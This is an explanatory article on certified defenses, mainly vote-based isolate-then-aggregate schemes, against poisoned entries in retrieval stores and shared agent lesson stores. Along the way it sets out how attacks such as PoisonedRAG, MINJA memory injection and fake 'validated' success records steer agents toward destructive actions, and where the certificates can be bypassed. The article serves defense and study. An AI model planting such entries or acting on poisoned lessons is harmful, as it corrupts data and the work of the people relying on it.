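# Certified defenses against poisoned entries in retrieval and shared agent lesson stores

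## Shared lesson stores, poisoned entries and certified robustness

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a query using passages retrieved from a store. The store may hold encyclopedia articles, company documents, or notes that AI agents (language models that act through software tools) have left for one another. Anyone who can write to the store can influence the model's later answers. A poisoned entry is one whose content an attacker chose in order to change an answer or an action, and a handful of such entries can be enough to do so.

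A certified defense processes retrieved material so that, for certain queries, the answer provably stays correct whatever an attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of entries. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, presented what they believe is the first such defense for free-form text. Earlier proofs of this kind mostly concerned classifiers, which pick from a short fixed list of labels.

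### From a query to an answer

A standard RAG system works in two stages, as Tran, Dang and colleagues set out in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026). In the retrieval stage, an encoder turns the query and every entry into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The retriever scores each entry by how close its vector lies to that of the query and returns the k best. In the generation stage, the model receives everything as one prompt:

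r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ)

Here i is the instruction, q the query, p₁ to pₖ the retrieved passages and r the response; ⊕ joins texts end to end. The retrieval stage selects entries only by similarity and doesn't check whether they are true. Since the k passages share one prompt, a single passage can change how the model treats the others, for instance if it includes a claim that all older advice is out of date.

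A lesson store is a shared collection of short texts in which agents record what they learned, for other agents to retrieve. *Forage V2* (2026) describes a typical design. After each run, the agents extract lessons from its record, label each one as universal, domain-specific or task-specific, and save it as a separate file. Later agents start with an index of these files and treat the contents as advice, which they sometimes follow closely and sometimes ignore. The software company SAP runs such a store for some of its internal teams. According to *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a user approves each contribution, a pipeline rewrites it as a question and answer, and other coding agents retrieve it when they need it. The store held roughly 1,140 of these memories at the time, linked to 35 tools and frameworks. A store this small may hold few honest lessons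 about any one kind of failure.

The running example is a company whose coding agents share a lesson store. One agent is applying a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a live database, when the script fails halfway. The agent queries the store with the error message and gets back ten lessons. It can roll the database back to its earlier state (option A) or force the migration through by skipping the check that stopped it (option B). For this failure, A is right and B destroys data. An attacker wants the agent to choose B, and there may be no person monitoring the agent when it does.

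### Poisoning in practice

Most later work uses the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) as its reference point. Each poisoned text has two pieces. The first is meant to get the text retrieved, and an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can copy the target question, because no other text is more similar to it. The second is meant to produce the wrong answer. Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 for about 30 words supporting a false answer of their choice, checked that a model reading only those words gave that answer, and tried again if it did not. One to three attempts were usually enough. For the migration query, the attacker would paste in the likely error message and add two sentences in favor of forcing the change through.

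The attack produced the false answer for 97% of the target questions against a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts built for the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions. Zou and colleagues injected five poisoned texts per question, which is fewer than two per million texts in the store. The system retrieved five passages for each question, and on average 96% of them were poisoned. When it retrieved more than five, the results included more clean passages and the success rate fell.

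More telling for anyone designing a defense is an experiment in which they fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five. The attack success rates, for an attacker without access to the retriever, were these:

| Poisoned passages among 5 | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
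| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that attacks of this type work only when poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. Attacks with a single poisoned passage succeeded half the time, but this may not refute the claim, because a clean passage need not contain the answer. Without any attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so in some of the single-passage attacks, probably none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer.

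Agents write their own memories without the editors that Wikipedia has, which gives attackers another route. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker can only send queries and read outputs, like an ordinary user, but all users share the agent's memory. For example, an attacker may want questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker sends a normal question about A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under B. The agent follows the remark and stores the question with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats this with a shorter remark each time, while the agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and copies their reasoning. Eventually the remark is gone, and the memory contains a normal question paired with false reasoning.

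Averaged over their test settings, 98.2% of the attack queries planted such a record, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim produced the attacker's reasoning. But the memories were small. They began empty or with four records, and for most of the agents the experimenters mixed 15 attack queries with 50 harmless ones. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless queries, and the effect depended on the setting. On one set of hospital records, increasing the number from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, but on a second hospital dataset and in a shopping task the rate stayed above 80%.

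The closest match to a poisoned lesson is the fake success story. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) hid a set of records in a documentation file. Their target, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o, read the file and executed a block of code in it, which wrote a store of 110 past "experiences". Ten of these contained unsafe shortcuts tagged "validated" and "safe". One of the ten amounts to skipping the strict schema check and marking validation as passed, which is effectively option B. The poisoned records were 9% of the store, but they made up 23 of the 48 records (47.9%) that the agent retrieved over 12 ordinary queries. Srivastava and He did not measure how often the agent then did something harmful, and the attacker's file also supplied the 100 benign records. Their figure is good evidence about how poisoned entries rank but weak evidence about the damage they cause.

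All of these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, but the problem remains. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested five agent designs with four language models against an attacker who could only send the user emails. The agents stored the poisoned memory in about 98% of cases, and in about 60% it later came back and altered what the agent did. Torres and colleagues object that MINJA assumes direct access to the victim's agent, which an outsider would rarely have. The objection is fair for a personal assistant but much weaker for a shared lesson store, because many parties are supposed to contribute to it.

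*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower but still worrying average attack success rate of 50.46% on two other agent systems, where an attack succeeds if the attacker's instruction ends up in memory. One of the paper's six classes of attack, false precedent insertion, adds a fabricated record of a past task in the same format as the agent's real ones. The study excludes stores shared by several users, so its results apply to a fleet only by analogy.

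### Three attacker budgets

No defense can hold against an attacker who writes every entry, so every proof assumes a budget that limits what the attacker can write. This budget can count any of three things, and a claim of certified robustness means little unless the reader knows which one it counts.

The first budget, t, is the number of poisoned entries in the whole store, retrieved or not. The second, k′, is the number of poisoned passages among the k retrieved for one query. The third is the number of dishonest contributors, meaning people or agents with write access who act for the attacker. If one compromised coding agent writes 40 poisoned lessons about migrations, there is one dishonest contributor and t = 40. For the failed migration, k′ could be as high as ten, the full retrieved set, but it is probably zero for a query about image compression.

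Xiang and colleagues certify against k′ and mostly evaluate the case k′ = 1 with k = 10. Their motivating application is web search, where they reason that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. That reasoning does not apply well to a lesson store. In *PoisonedRAG*, five entries in 2.7 million filled almost every retrieved place, and in *MemoryGraft*, ten entries filled an average of nearly two of the four places per query. A limit on t does not keep k′ below k unless t is smaller than k, which is why some defenses divide the whole store before retrieval.

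Organizations often find it natural to count dishonest contributors, since a security team can debate a claim like "no more than two of our 60 agents are compromised". *MemPoison* (2026) describes shared workplace assistants in which a message from any member, or from one hijacked account, can affect the agent's responses to everybody else. Converting a limit on dishonest contributors into a limit on poisoned entries, t, requires a quota. If each contributor may hold at most m entries and d contributors are dishonest, then t ≤ d·m. Without a quota, one dishonest contributor can add any number of poisoned entries. The quota also assumes that accounts are hard to obtain. Dong and colleagues point out that several attackers acting together can get around rate limits, and that stolen identities defeat the separation of users' memories.

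All three counts also miss lessons that honest agents write after being misled by poisoned ones. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned lesson, forces a migration through, sees no error and records the episode as a success. An honest contributor has then written a lesson in favor of B. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes contamination spreading this way through shared stores and messages between agents. A budget that covers only the entries the attacker wrote will be too small, and the shortfall will grow while the contamination goes unnoticed.

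### Injecting entries and modifying them

The budget must also specify what the attacker may do with each entry. Xiang and colleagues distinguish passage injection, where the attacker adds k′ passages but cannot alter or reorder the benign ones, from passage modification, where the attacker rewrites k′ existing passages.

If an attacker injects two lessons into the top ten, the two lowest-ranked honest lessons drop out and the defender knows in advance which eight will remain. If the attacker can instead modify two of the ten, any two honest lessons can be lost, including the clearest and most relevant ones, so a proof against modification has to hold for all 45 possible pairs.

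Whether an attacker can only inject lessons or can also modify existing ones depends on how the store handles writing. In *Forage V2* new lessons never overwrite old ones, so a contributor who uses the normal route can only inject. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, also allows for systems that extract facts from an interaction, link them, or merge them with existing entries. If a curation step merges a poisoned lesson into an honest one, the attacker's single injection in effect modifies an existing entry. A certificate that covers only injection would then rest on a false assumption, even though no outsider had permission to edit entries.

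### Passing tests and having a proof

Defenses are usually evaluated by attacking them. Dong and colleagues did this with a detector, a language model instructed to flag any query suggesting that one patient's data is stored under another's name. It caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one hospital dataset and 130 of 135 on the other, so a test on the hospital data alone would have given a detection rate of about 97%. On the shopping agent, where the same attack was worded differently, it caught none of 135.

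Stronger tests make this mistake less likely but cannot exclude it. What one wants to know is the worst case. Let M(r, a) score a response r against the correct answer a, with 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Xiang and colleagues define the robustness of a defense on one query as the largest number τ such that

M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every response r′ that the defense could give under any attack within the budget. The attacker may know the defense, the model, the store and the query, and may write anything at all in the k′ passages. So the condition covers infinitely many attacks, and no list of trials exhausts them. Each trial can show only that the worst case is at least *that* bad. Accuracy under a tested attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. A certificate supplies a lower limit, and the truth lies somewhere between the two.

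Certified accuracy is the share of test queries for which this lower limit is 1. For example, a certified accuracy of 70% for one injected passage among ten means that for 70% of the test queries, there is a proof that the system answers correctly whatever text the attacker puts into one passage per query and wherever that passage ranks. The system gets some of the remaining queries wrong even without an attacker, and it may answer others correctly under every possible attack, but without a proof. The 70% figure therefore doesn't imply that attacks succeed 30% of the time.

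The 70% figure was also measured on a specific test set, using the correct answers and the passages retrieved before any poisoning. An agent in the middle of a failed migration has neither, and it cannot know whether the ten lessons it retrieved are already compromised. The figure applies to live queries only to the extent that they resemble the tested ones.

Certified accuracy guarantees nothing once the number of poisoned passages exceeds the budget. With a budget of one, a second poisoned passage could leave accuracy at 70% or reduce it to zero. *PoisonedRAG* needed about two language model calls for each additional text, so an attacker who knows the budget can easily exceed it unless something outside the certificate, such as a quota or a review step, prevents this.

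### When the passages cannot settle the question

No defense of this kind can protect every query. Xiang and colleagues divide retrieved passages into useful ones, noisy ones that are honest but irrelevant, and malicious ones. They argue that the problem is solvable only while useful passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person could not identify the right answer using only the passages.

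Suppose three lessons support A, three support B, and the rest concern something else. This set could have come from an honest fleet that learned A and an attacker who prefers B, or from an honest fleet that learned B and an attacker who prefers A. Any rule that looks only at the text gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. If the poisoned lessons are in the majority, a rule that follows the majority gives the answer the attacker wants.

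The limit depends on the number of useful passages, which can be much smaller than k. Suppose four of the ten lessons retrieved for the failed migration deal with this failure, at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 8. An attacker who injects two lessons pushes out ranks 9 and 10, so all four useful lessons remain. An attacker who injects three also pushes out rank 8, which leaves three useful lessons and three poisoned ones. This is a tie, even though seven of the ten retrieved lessons are still honest. Retrieving more entries raises the limit only if the additional entries address the question.

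The argument assumes that the defense has no evidence beyond the lessons themselves. Xiang and colleagues exclude the model's own knowledge because it is unreliable, and rankings and timestamps because an attacker can manipulate them. A fleet may have better outside evidence, such as a record of who wrote each lesson or a copy of the database on which to test the rollback. With such evidence it can sometimes get the right answer even when the poisoned lessons are in the majority, but the proof then depends on that evidence too. Without it, no method could withstand more than two injected lessons in the migration example. How close a real defense comes to that limit depends on how it combines the answers. For a vote, it depends on the margin, which is the winning answer's lead over the runner-up.

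## Answering from separate groups of passages and taking a vote

A poisoned lesson is dangerous in standard RAG largely because it shares a prompt with the clean ones. RobustRAG, a defense built by Xiang and colleagues, avoids this with a strategy they call isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the query several times, each time from a different part of the retrieved material. RobustRAG then combines the answers using a rule that limits the weight of each one.

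The simplest way to combine answers is to take a vote, which works when the possible answers form a short fixed list. In the failed migration, for example, the agent must either roll back (A) or force the script through (B). For free text, RobustRAG counts keywords or adds up the model's probabilities for the next word, but the logic is easiest to see with votes.

### The procedure

The system retrieves k passages in rank order and cuts the list into groups of ω neighbors. Ranks 1 to ω form the first group, the next ω ranks form the second, and so on. This gives m = ⌈k/ω⌉ groups, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the last group may be smaller than the rest. The model then answers from each group gⱼ in a prompt of its own:

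rⱼ = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ gⱼ)

Each rⱼ is an isolated answer. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists the candidate answers, instructs the model to rely on the passages and not on its training, and offers "No information found" as an extra option. Choosing this option counts as abstaining. The candidate with the most votes wins.

Every passage sits in exactly one group, so an attacker who controls k′ passages can affect at most k′ groups. The prompts for the other groups contain nothing the attacker wrote. This protects the vote only if the same prompt always produces the same answer, so Xiang and colleagues use greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. The protection also fails if the calls share a conversation history or a scratchpad, because a poisoned passage in one call could then reach the others.

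The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the vote of every group that contains a poisoned passage. The guarantee is therefore the same whether the passage argues for B, lies about the evidence or orders the model to answer B.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes a defense that turns raw text into structured claims before any agent can act on it. It objects that each isolated call in RobustRAG still reads the raw and possibly poisoned passage. The vote count already allows for poisoned passages affecting some calls. But the objection is serious if the calls can use tools, because a call that reads a poisoned lesson might force the migration through before the votes are counted, and the certificate covers only the final answer. Isolated calls should therefore have no tools, and the program that counts the votes should accept one listed option per call and treat any other output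 as an abstention.

### What a certificate must establish

The robustness τ of a defense on one query is the lowest score that any attack within the budget can produce. To find it, let P be the clean list of k retrieved passages, and let 𝒜(P, k′) be the set of all lists that an attacker can turn P into by injecting k′ passages. If D(P′) is the defense's answer from the list P′, then the set of answers the attacker can bring about is

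R = { D(P′) : P′ ∈ 𝒜(P, k′) }

and τ is the smallest value of M(r, a) for any answer r in R.

Although 𝒜(P, k′) is infinite, voting keeps R small because R can contain only answers from the list of options. If the margin is large enough, R contains only the current winner r*, and τ = M(r*, a). An answer that was wrong before any attack therefore adds nothing to certified accuracy, even if no attacker can change it. When the margin is too small, Xiang and colleagues set τ to 0.

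A developer who computes τ on a test set knows that the list is clean, but a deployed agent cannot be sure that its list is. The two cases need different rules, and most confusion about what the vote guarantees comes from applying one case's rule to the other.

### The rule for a clean list

Suppose a developer has a list of passages known to be clean and wants to know whether the answer drawn from it would survive an injection. Let ω = 1, so each passage has its own vote.

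Since k′ injected passages push out only the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones, the honest passages at ranks 1 to k − k′ stay in the list wherever the injected ones land, and their votes do not change. Among these survivors, let n_A be the number of votes for the leading answer A, and n_B the number for the runner-up B. The attacker can add k′ votes to B but cannot take any away from A. After the attack, A has at least n_A votes and B has at most n_B + k′, so A is certain to win if

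n_A − n_B > k′

This is the clean-list rule, which requires the margin among the top k − k′ passages to exceed k′. Any third option starts with no more votes than B, so the rule covers it too.

As an example, take a more common migration failure, one for which the store holds plenty of lessons. The isolated answers from the ten retrieved lessons, in rank order, are

A, A, B, A, A, abstain, A, B, A, A

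To certify the answer against k′ injected lessons, the developer deletes the last k′ votes and checks the margin among the rest:

| k′ | Ranks that survive | Votes for A | Votes for B | Margin | Greater than k′? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–9 | 6 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 1–8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 1–7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 1–6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | no |

The answer A is certified for up to three injected lessons. With four, the attacker can add four votes for B to the one honest vote for B that remains, and B wins 5 to 4. The margin rises again at k′ = 3 because the lesson at rank 8, which drops out there, had produced a vote for B. The developer can still stop at the first failure, because a larger budget is never a disadvantage to the attacker, who can make the extra lesson a copy of the honest one it displaces.

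The rule assumes that injection leaves the honest passages in the same order. This holds when the retriever scores each entry on its own, but it may fail if a later step compares entries with each other. For instance, a filter that removes near-duplicates could delete several honest lessons because a poisoned one resembles all of them, and one injection would then remove more than one honest vote.

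### The rule for a list that may already be poisoned

An agent in the middle of a failed migration sees ten votes and doesn't know which of them, if any, the attacker controls. At best, it can establish that its answer is the one the clean list would have produced. Xiang and colleagues certify only from clean passages, but the same kind of counting gives a rule for this case too.

Again take ω = 1, and suppose that at most k′ of the observed passages are poisoned. The clean list would have contained the honest passages that the agent can see, plus up to k′ others that the poisoned ones pushed out. Let o_A and o_B be the observed votes for the leader and the runner-up. Two things could have happened out of the agent's sight:

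- Up to k′ of the votes for A may come from poisoned passages, so in the clean list A has at least o_A − k′ votes.
- Up to k′ honest passages may have dropped out, and all of them might have produced votes for B, so in the clean list B has at most o_B + k′ votes.

The clean margin is therefore at least o_A − o_B − 2k′, and the observed answer matches the clean one if

o_A − o_B > 2k′

Call this the live rule. It uses all k votes, and the margin must be more than twice the budget.

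If the agent observes the ten votes in the example, A leads B by seven votes to two, a margin of 5. That exceeds 2 × 2 = 4 but not 2 × 3 = 6, so the live rule certifies the answer for up to two poisoned lessons, compared with three under the clean-list rule.

Suppose the attacker wants A for this failure, perhaps because rolling back would erase a day of orders, and has planted three of the seven lessons that favor A. These pushed out three honest lessons that favor B, so the clean vote was four for A and five for B. An agent that applied the clean-list rule to the observed votes would report that A is safe against three poisoned lessons, even though three poisoned lessons changed the result from B to A.

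If the observed margin is greater than k′ but not greater than 2k′, A stays ahead even after losing k′ votes. Most of the honest lessons *in the retrieved list* that take a side between A and B therefore favor A, but how the displaced lessons would have voted remains unknown.

The live rule has a close precedent in an older and simpler kind of classifier. A k-nearest-neighbors classifier labels a new example by finding the k most similar training examples and taking a vote among their labels. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that such a vote gives the same result after an attack on up to

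⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1

training examples, where s_a and s_b are the votes for the top two labels. Each poisoned example corrupts one voter at most, and in the worst case it turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. For a margin of 5 the formula gives 2, as the live rule does. Jia and colleagues start from the clean training set, but they measure the size of an attack in a way that gives the same number whichever of the two sets is the clean one. The argument therefore also runs backward, from a possibly poisoned set to the clean one.

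They also use a fixed order to break ties between training examples that are equally far from the new one, for example by a cryptographic hash, a number computed from the example's content. If the program picks between them at random, the set of neighbors can change for reasons unrelated to the attack, which makes the proof difficult. A lesson store needs the same precaution when two lessons have equal similarity scores.

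Ties in the vote also need a fixed rule, which can slightly improve the guarantee. If ties always go to rolling back, A is certified on a clean list when its margin is at least k′, while B still needs a margin of more than k′. This doesn't change the result in the example, because the margin at k′ = 4 is only 3.

Neither rule shows how many lessons are poisoned. The live rule guarantees only agreement with the clean list, so if the honest agents all learned the wrong lesson, the certified answer will be wrong.

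### Abstaining

Most stores will not have eight relevant lessons about one failure. For the migration that fails halfway, only the four lessons at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 8 were useful. Suppose the model answers A from each of those four and abstains on the other six. With two injected lessons, ranks 1 to 8 remain and the margin is 4, which exceeds 2. With three, rank 8 also drops out and the margin is 3, which does not exceed 3. The vote therefore withstands two injected lessons, the most that any method relying on the lessons alone can withstand.

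It reaches that limit only because the model abstains correctly. If the model instead guessed B at ranks 3, 4 and 6 and A at ranks 7, 9 and 10, the margin among ranks 1 to 8 would be 5 − 3 = 2, and the certificate would cover only one injected lesson. If it guessed B whenever it had no evidence, B would win 6 to 4 without any attack. The margin also shrinks by one vote each time the model abstains on a useful lesson.

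It is best not to count abstentions in a vote between A and B, because if "no information" could win, the six irrelevant lessons would outvote the four useful ones. But this creates a risk for rare failures, where there may be no honest lesson that addresses the problem. Every honest vote is then an abstention, and a single poisoned lesson wins 1 to 0. Under the live rule, that answer isn't certified against even one poisoned lesson, because its margin of 1 does not exceed 2. An agent that didn't check the margin would act on the attacker's answer.

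The counting program must also recognize abstentions however the model words them. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on poisoned agent memories, describes the problem with comparing answers as exact strings. Honest runs word "I don't know" in many ways, so their votes are split among different strings. The poisoned runs all repeat the same claim, so they can win even as a minority. When the experimenters counted verdicts instead of strings, the attack's success rate fell by a factor of about 2.5, to 37.8% of 450 trials. The factor is rough because they did not repeat the string vote at that sample size. A prompt that asks for a single letter from a fixed list mostly avoids the problem.

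### The size of the groups

With one lesson per group (ω = 1), the model never sees two lessons together, but some questions need two to answer. For example, one lesson might say that rolling back is safe only if the migration tool saved a checkpoint, and another might explain how to find out whether it did. Larger groups give the model more information for each answer, and Xiang and colleagues found that they generally improve accuracy when nothing is poisoned.

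Larger groups produce fewer votes. With k = 10 and ω = 3 there are four groups: ranks 1–3, 4–6, 7–9, and rank 10 by itself. Two poisoned lessons in different groups can control two of the four votes, and the two unpoisoned groups can then at best force a tie. With ω = k there is one group and one vote, which is standard RAG, and a single poisoned lesson can decide the answer.

In general, the honest groups can outvote the corrupted ones only if m − k′ > k′, that is, if m > 2k′. For ten passages, this gives the following upper limits, which assume that every honest group produces a vote for A:

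| Group size ω | Groups m | Most poisoned passages a vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Raising ω from 3 to 4 doesn't lower the limit, but with three groups and one corrupted, both honest groups must then produce votes for A.

Larger groups also complicate the proof. When ω = 1, the rank of an injected passage doesn't matter, because the same honest votes survive wherever it lands. When ω is larger, an injected passage pushes every passage below it down by one place, changing which honest passages are grouped together.

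Xiang and colleagues use an example with six passages in groups of two to show how one injected passage can change the groups that don't contain it. The clean groups are p₁p₂, p₃p₄ and p₅p₆. If the attacker's passage lands at rank 1, it shares a group with p₁, p₆ drops out, and the other groups become p₂p₃ and p₄p₅. The model answered from neither pair in the clean run, so the votes from that run can't be used to predict its answers for them. If the attacker's passage lands at rank 3, the groups without it are p₁p₂ and p₄p₅.

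The certification procedure therefore goes through all C(k, k′) possible placements, one for each way to choose k′ ranks out of k. For each placement, it forms the groups, discards those that contain an injected passage, obtains answers from the rest, and checks whether the margin exceeds the number of discarded groups. The query's τ is the lowest value across all placements. Many placements leave the same groups without injected passages, so removing duplicates saves work. In the six-passage example, six placements reduce to three distinct cases. Ten passages with two injections have 45 placements before the procedure removes duplicates.

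The live rule fails completely for these larger groups. Suppose ten passages form five groups of two, and the passage at rank 1 is poisoned. Without it, every honest passage would move up one place, which would change all five groups and could change all five votes. An observed margin of 5 out of 5 therefore gives no guarantee about the clean vote.

An agent can get a valid guarantee by considering every set of up to k′ passages that might be poisoned. For each set, it removes those passages, closes the gaps and regroups the rest. It then runs the model on every group it can fill and checks that the margin exceeds the number of groups it can't fill because the passages they would have held were displaced. This takes many more model calls while the agent is waiting for an answer.

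A system could also group passages without regard to rank. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a defense for classifiers that divides the training data into parts, places each item by a hash of its content, so adding one item never moves another. If a system grouped retrieved passages this way, an injection would change only the group that the poisoned passage joins and the group that the displaced passage leaves. But each injection could then change two votes, each shifting the margin by up to 2, so the observed margin would have to exceed 4k′. That is a large margin to require of a vote over ten retrieved lessons, and only with ω = 1 is the live guarantee simple without requiring so large a margin.

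### When the attacker can modify passages

The clean-list rule covers only injection. An attacker who can modify existing passages will modify those that most strongly support the correct answer.

*Run-Off Election* (2023), a defense for classifiers trained on separate parts of a dataset, calculates how much each changed vote narrows the gap between the leading answer and its rival. Moving a vote from the leader to the rival narrows the gap by 2, and moving it to any other answer narrows the gap by 1. The gap also narrows by 1 if the attacker garbles a lesson so that the model abstains instead of voting for the leader. The worst case is therefore that k′ votes move from the leader to the rival, so with ω = 1 a clean list is certified against modification if its margin over all k passages exceeds 2k′.

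In the example of the common failure, the clean margin is 5, so the answer is certified against three injected lessons but only two modified ones. An attacker who injects three lessons pushes out the lessons ranked 8, 9 and 10, one of which already favored B, so A loses at most two votes. An attacker who modifies three lessons can turn three votes for A into votes for B, and B wins 5 to 4.

The threshold is the same as in the live rule because both compare two lists that differ in at most k′ votes, but the claims are different. For modification, a developer starts from a clean list and asks what an attack could do to it. The live rule is applied to a list that may already be poisoned, and its claim is about the clean version of that list.

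The number of cases grows quickly with larger groups. Xiang and colleagues treat a modification as a removal followed by an injection, so the procedure must check every choice of k′ passages to remove and, for each choice, every placement of the k′ new ones. For ten passages and k′ = 2, there are 45 × 45 = 2,025 combinations before duplicates are removed. Only the certification changes, not the defense that the agents run. In one of their multiple-choice tests with a single poisoned passage, certified accuracy was 71% against injection and 59% against modification.

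*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding threat model, in which the attacker can replace the documents at any k′ ranks but the others keep their ranks. The remaining documents then stay in the same groups, so only groups with a replaced document can change their answers, and a vote margin above 2k′ is enough for groups of any size. This model fits an attacker who edits an entry's text without affecting its rank, but not a store where the retriever ranks entries by that text, because editing a lesson will usually change its rank.

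For a lesson store with a curation step, the budget should count changed entries, not submissions, because one submission can change several entries. If the curator merges one poisoned submission into three honest lessons and all three are among the ten retrieved, then k′ = 3. A clean margin of 5 withstands only two modified lessons, so it would not cover that submission.

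## What separate answering costs in accuracy and computing

A model that reads one lesson at a time can't learn from comparing them, and querying it separately for each lesson takes more computing than querying it once. Xiang and colleagues measured both effects for RobustRAG on multiple-choice and short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, a benchmark about recent news; short-answer questions from Natural Questions; and writing short biographies.

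The evaluation used 100 queries from each question set and 50 people for the biographies, because certifying even one query can take many model calls. Google Search supplied ten passages per query (k = 10), each passage formed its own group (ω = 1), and the attacker could inject one passage (k′ = 1). A short answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. GPT-3.5 scored each biography from 0 to 100 by comparing it with one that GPT-4 had written from the person's Wikipedia page.

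For multiple-choice questions, the defense takes a vote among the isolated answers. For free text, the keyword version keeps the words that occur in enough isolated answers and has the model answer again from those words alone. The probability version adds up the next-word probabilities from all the isolated prompts and uses the totals to write a single answer word by word.

| Task | Model | Method | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified |
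|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Llama-2-7B | vote | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | GPT-3.5 | vote | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Mistral-7B | keywords | 69 | 71 | 38 |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Mistral-7B | probabilities | 69 | 62 | 37 |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | GPT-3.5 | keywords | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B | keywords | 57 | 56 | 31 |
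| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | keywords | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| Biographies (score) | Llama-2-7B | keywords | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies (score) | GPT-3.5 | keywords | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

All three models are old and much weaker than current ones, so the table is better evidence of which tasks lose the most than of how much a system built today would lose.

### Reading the figures

With only 100 queries, chance can change these percentages substantially. The standard error of a share p measured on n queries is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 38% in the third row, it is 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 28.5% to 47.5%. This uncertainty applies to how many other queries of the same kind the system could certify, and doesn't affect the proofs for those 38 queries.

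The rise from 69% to 71% is therefore not evidence that isolation improves answers. GPT-3.5's fall from 65.4% to 56.4% looks more serious, but whether chance could explain it depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Chance is an unlikely explanation if 12 answers got worse and 3 got better, but a plausible one if 20 got worse and 11 got better.

GPT-3.5's figures are probably averages over several runs, because one run of 100 right-or-wrong answers can't produce a figure like 65.4%. If the answers varied between runs, GPT-3.5's certificates are weaker than those of the other two models, because the proof requires the same prompt to produce the same answer every time.

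Separate answering lowers certified accuracy much more for free text than for a multiple-choice vote. With multiple choice, RobustRAG could certify 88% to 91% of the answers it got right. With short free-text answers, the share was 43% to 68%, depending on the model, dataset and method. Choosing from a list is an easier task, but the gap is still a strong reason to give agents a list of options wherever the decision allows it. For example, the agent with the failed migration only has to choose between rolling back and forcing the script through.

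Certified accuracy should also be compared with the model's accuracy without retrieval, which poisoned entries can't affect. On RealtimeQA, Mistral got 8% right without retrieval, so a certified accuracy of 38% is a real gain. On Natural Questions, it got 30% right without retrieval, while its certified accuracy with RobustRAG was 26% using keywords and 29% using probabilities. Someone who cared only about the guaranteed minimum would have done as well on Natural Questions by switching retrieval off.

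Some of the keyword certificates may also be unsound. In the short-answer tests, a keyword was kept if it appeared in at least a fifth of the answers that did not abstain or in three of them, whichever was fewer. When five or fewer passages produce an answer, one occurrence is enough, so a single poisoned passage can put any word on the final list. The certification procedure in Xiang and colleagues' paper checks only words from the honest answers, so it misses this case. Unless their code handles it separately, the certified figures include some answers that an attacker could change. A builder can avoid the problem by requiring every keyword to appear in more than k′ answers.

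The biography scores of 38.8 for Llama-2 and 45.6 for Mistral, both from the probability version with a setting tuned for clean performance, are estimates, not guarantees. When the defense could produce more than about a thousand different biographies under attack, Xiang and colleagues sometimes scored a random 100 of them and reported the lowest score, so the true worst case may be lower. Even an exact score wouldn't guarantee that any particular sentence in the biography is true.

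### Accuracy under attack

Xiang and colleagues also attacked the system with one poisoned passage among the ten. One attack inserted an instruction to output a chosen wrong answer, and the other inserted false text in the style of *PoisonedRAG*. In the question-answering tests, they repeated the malicious text ten times within the passage to strengthen the attack.

Without a defense, the inserted instruction produced the attacker's answer on 66% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, and the false text did so on 14% to 80%. With RobustRAG, neither attack succeeded on more than 15% of the questions. Using Mistral and the keyword method, RobustRAG still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under each attack, although it could certify only 38%.

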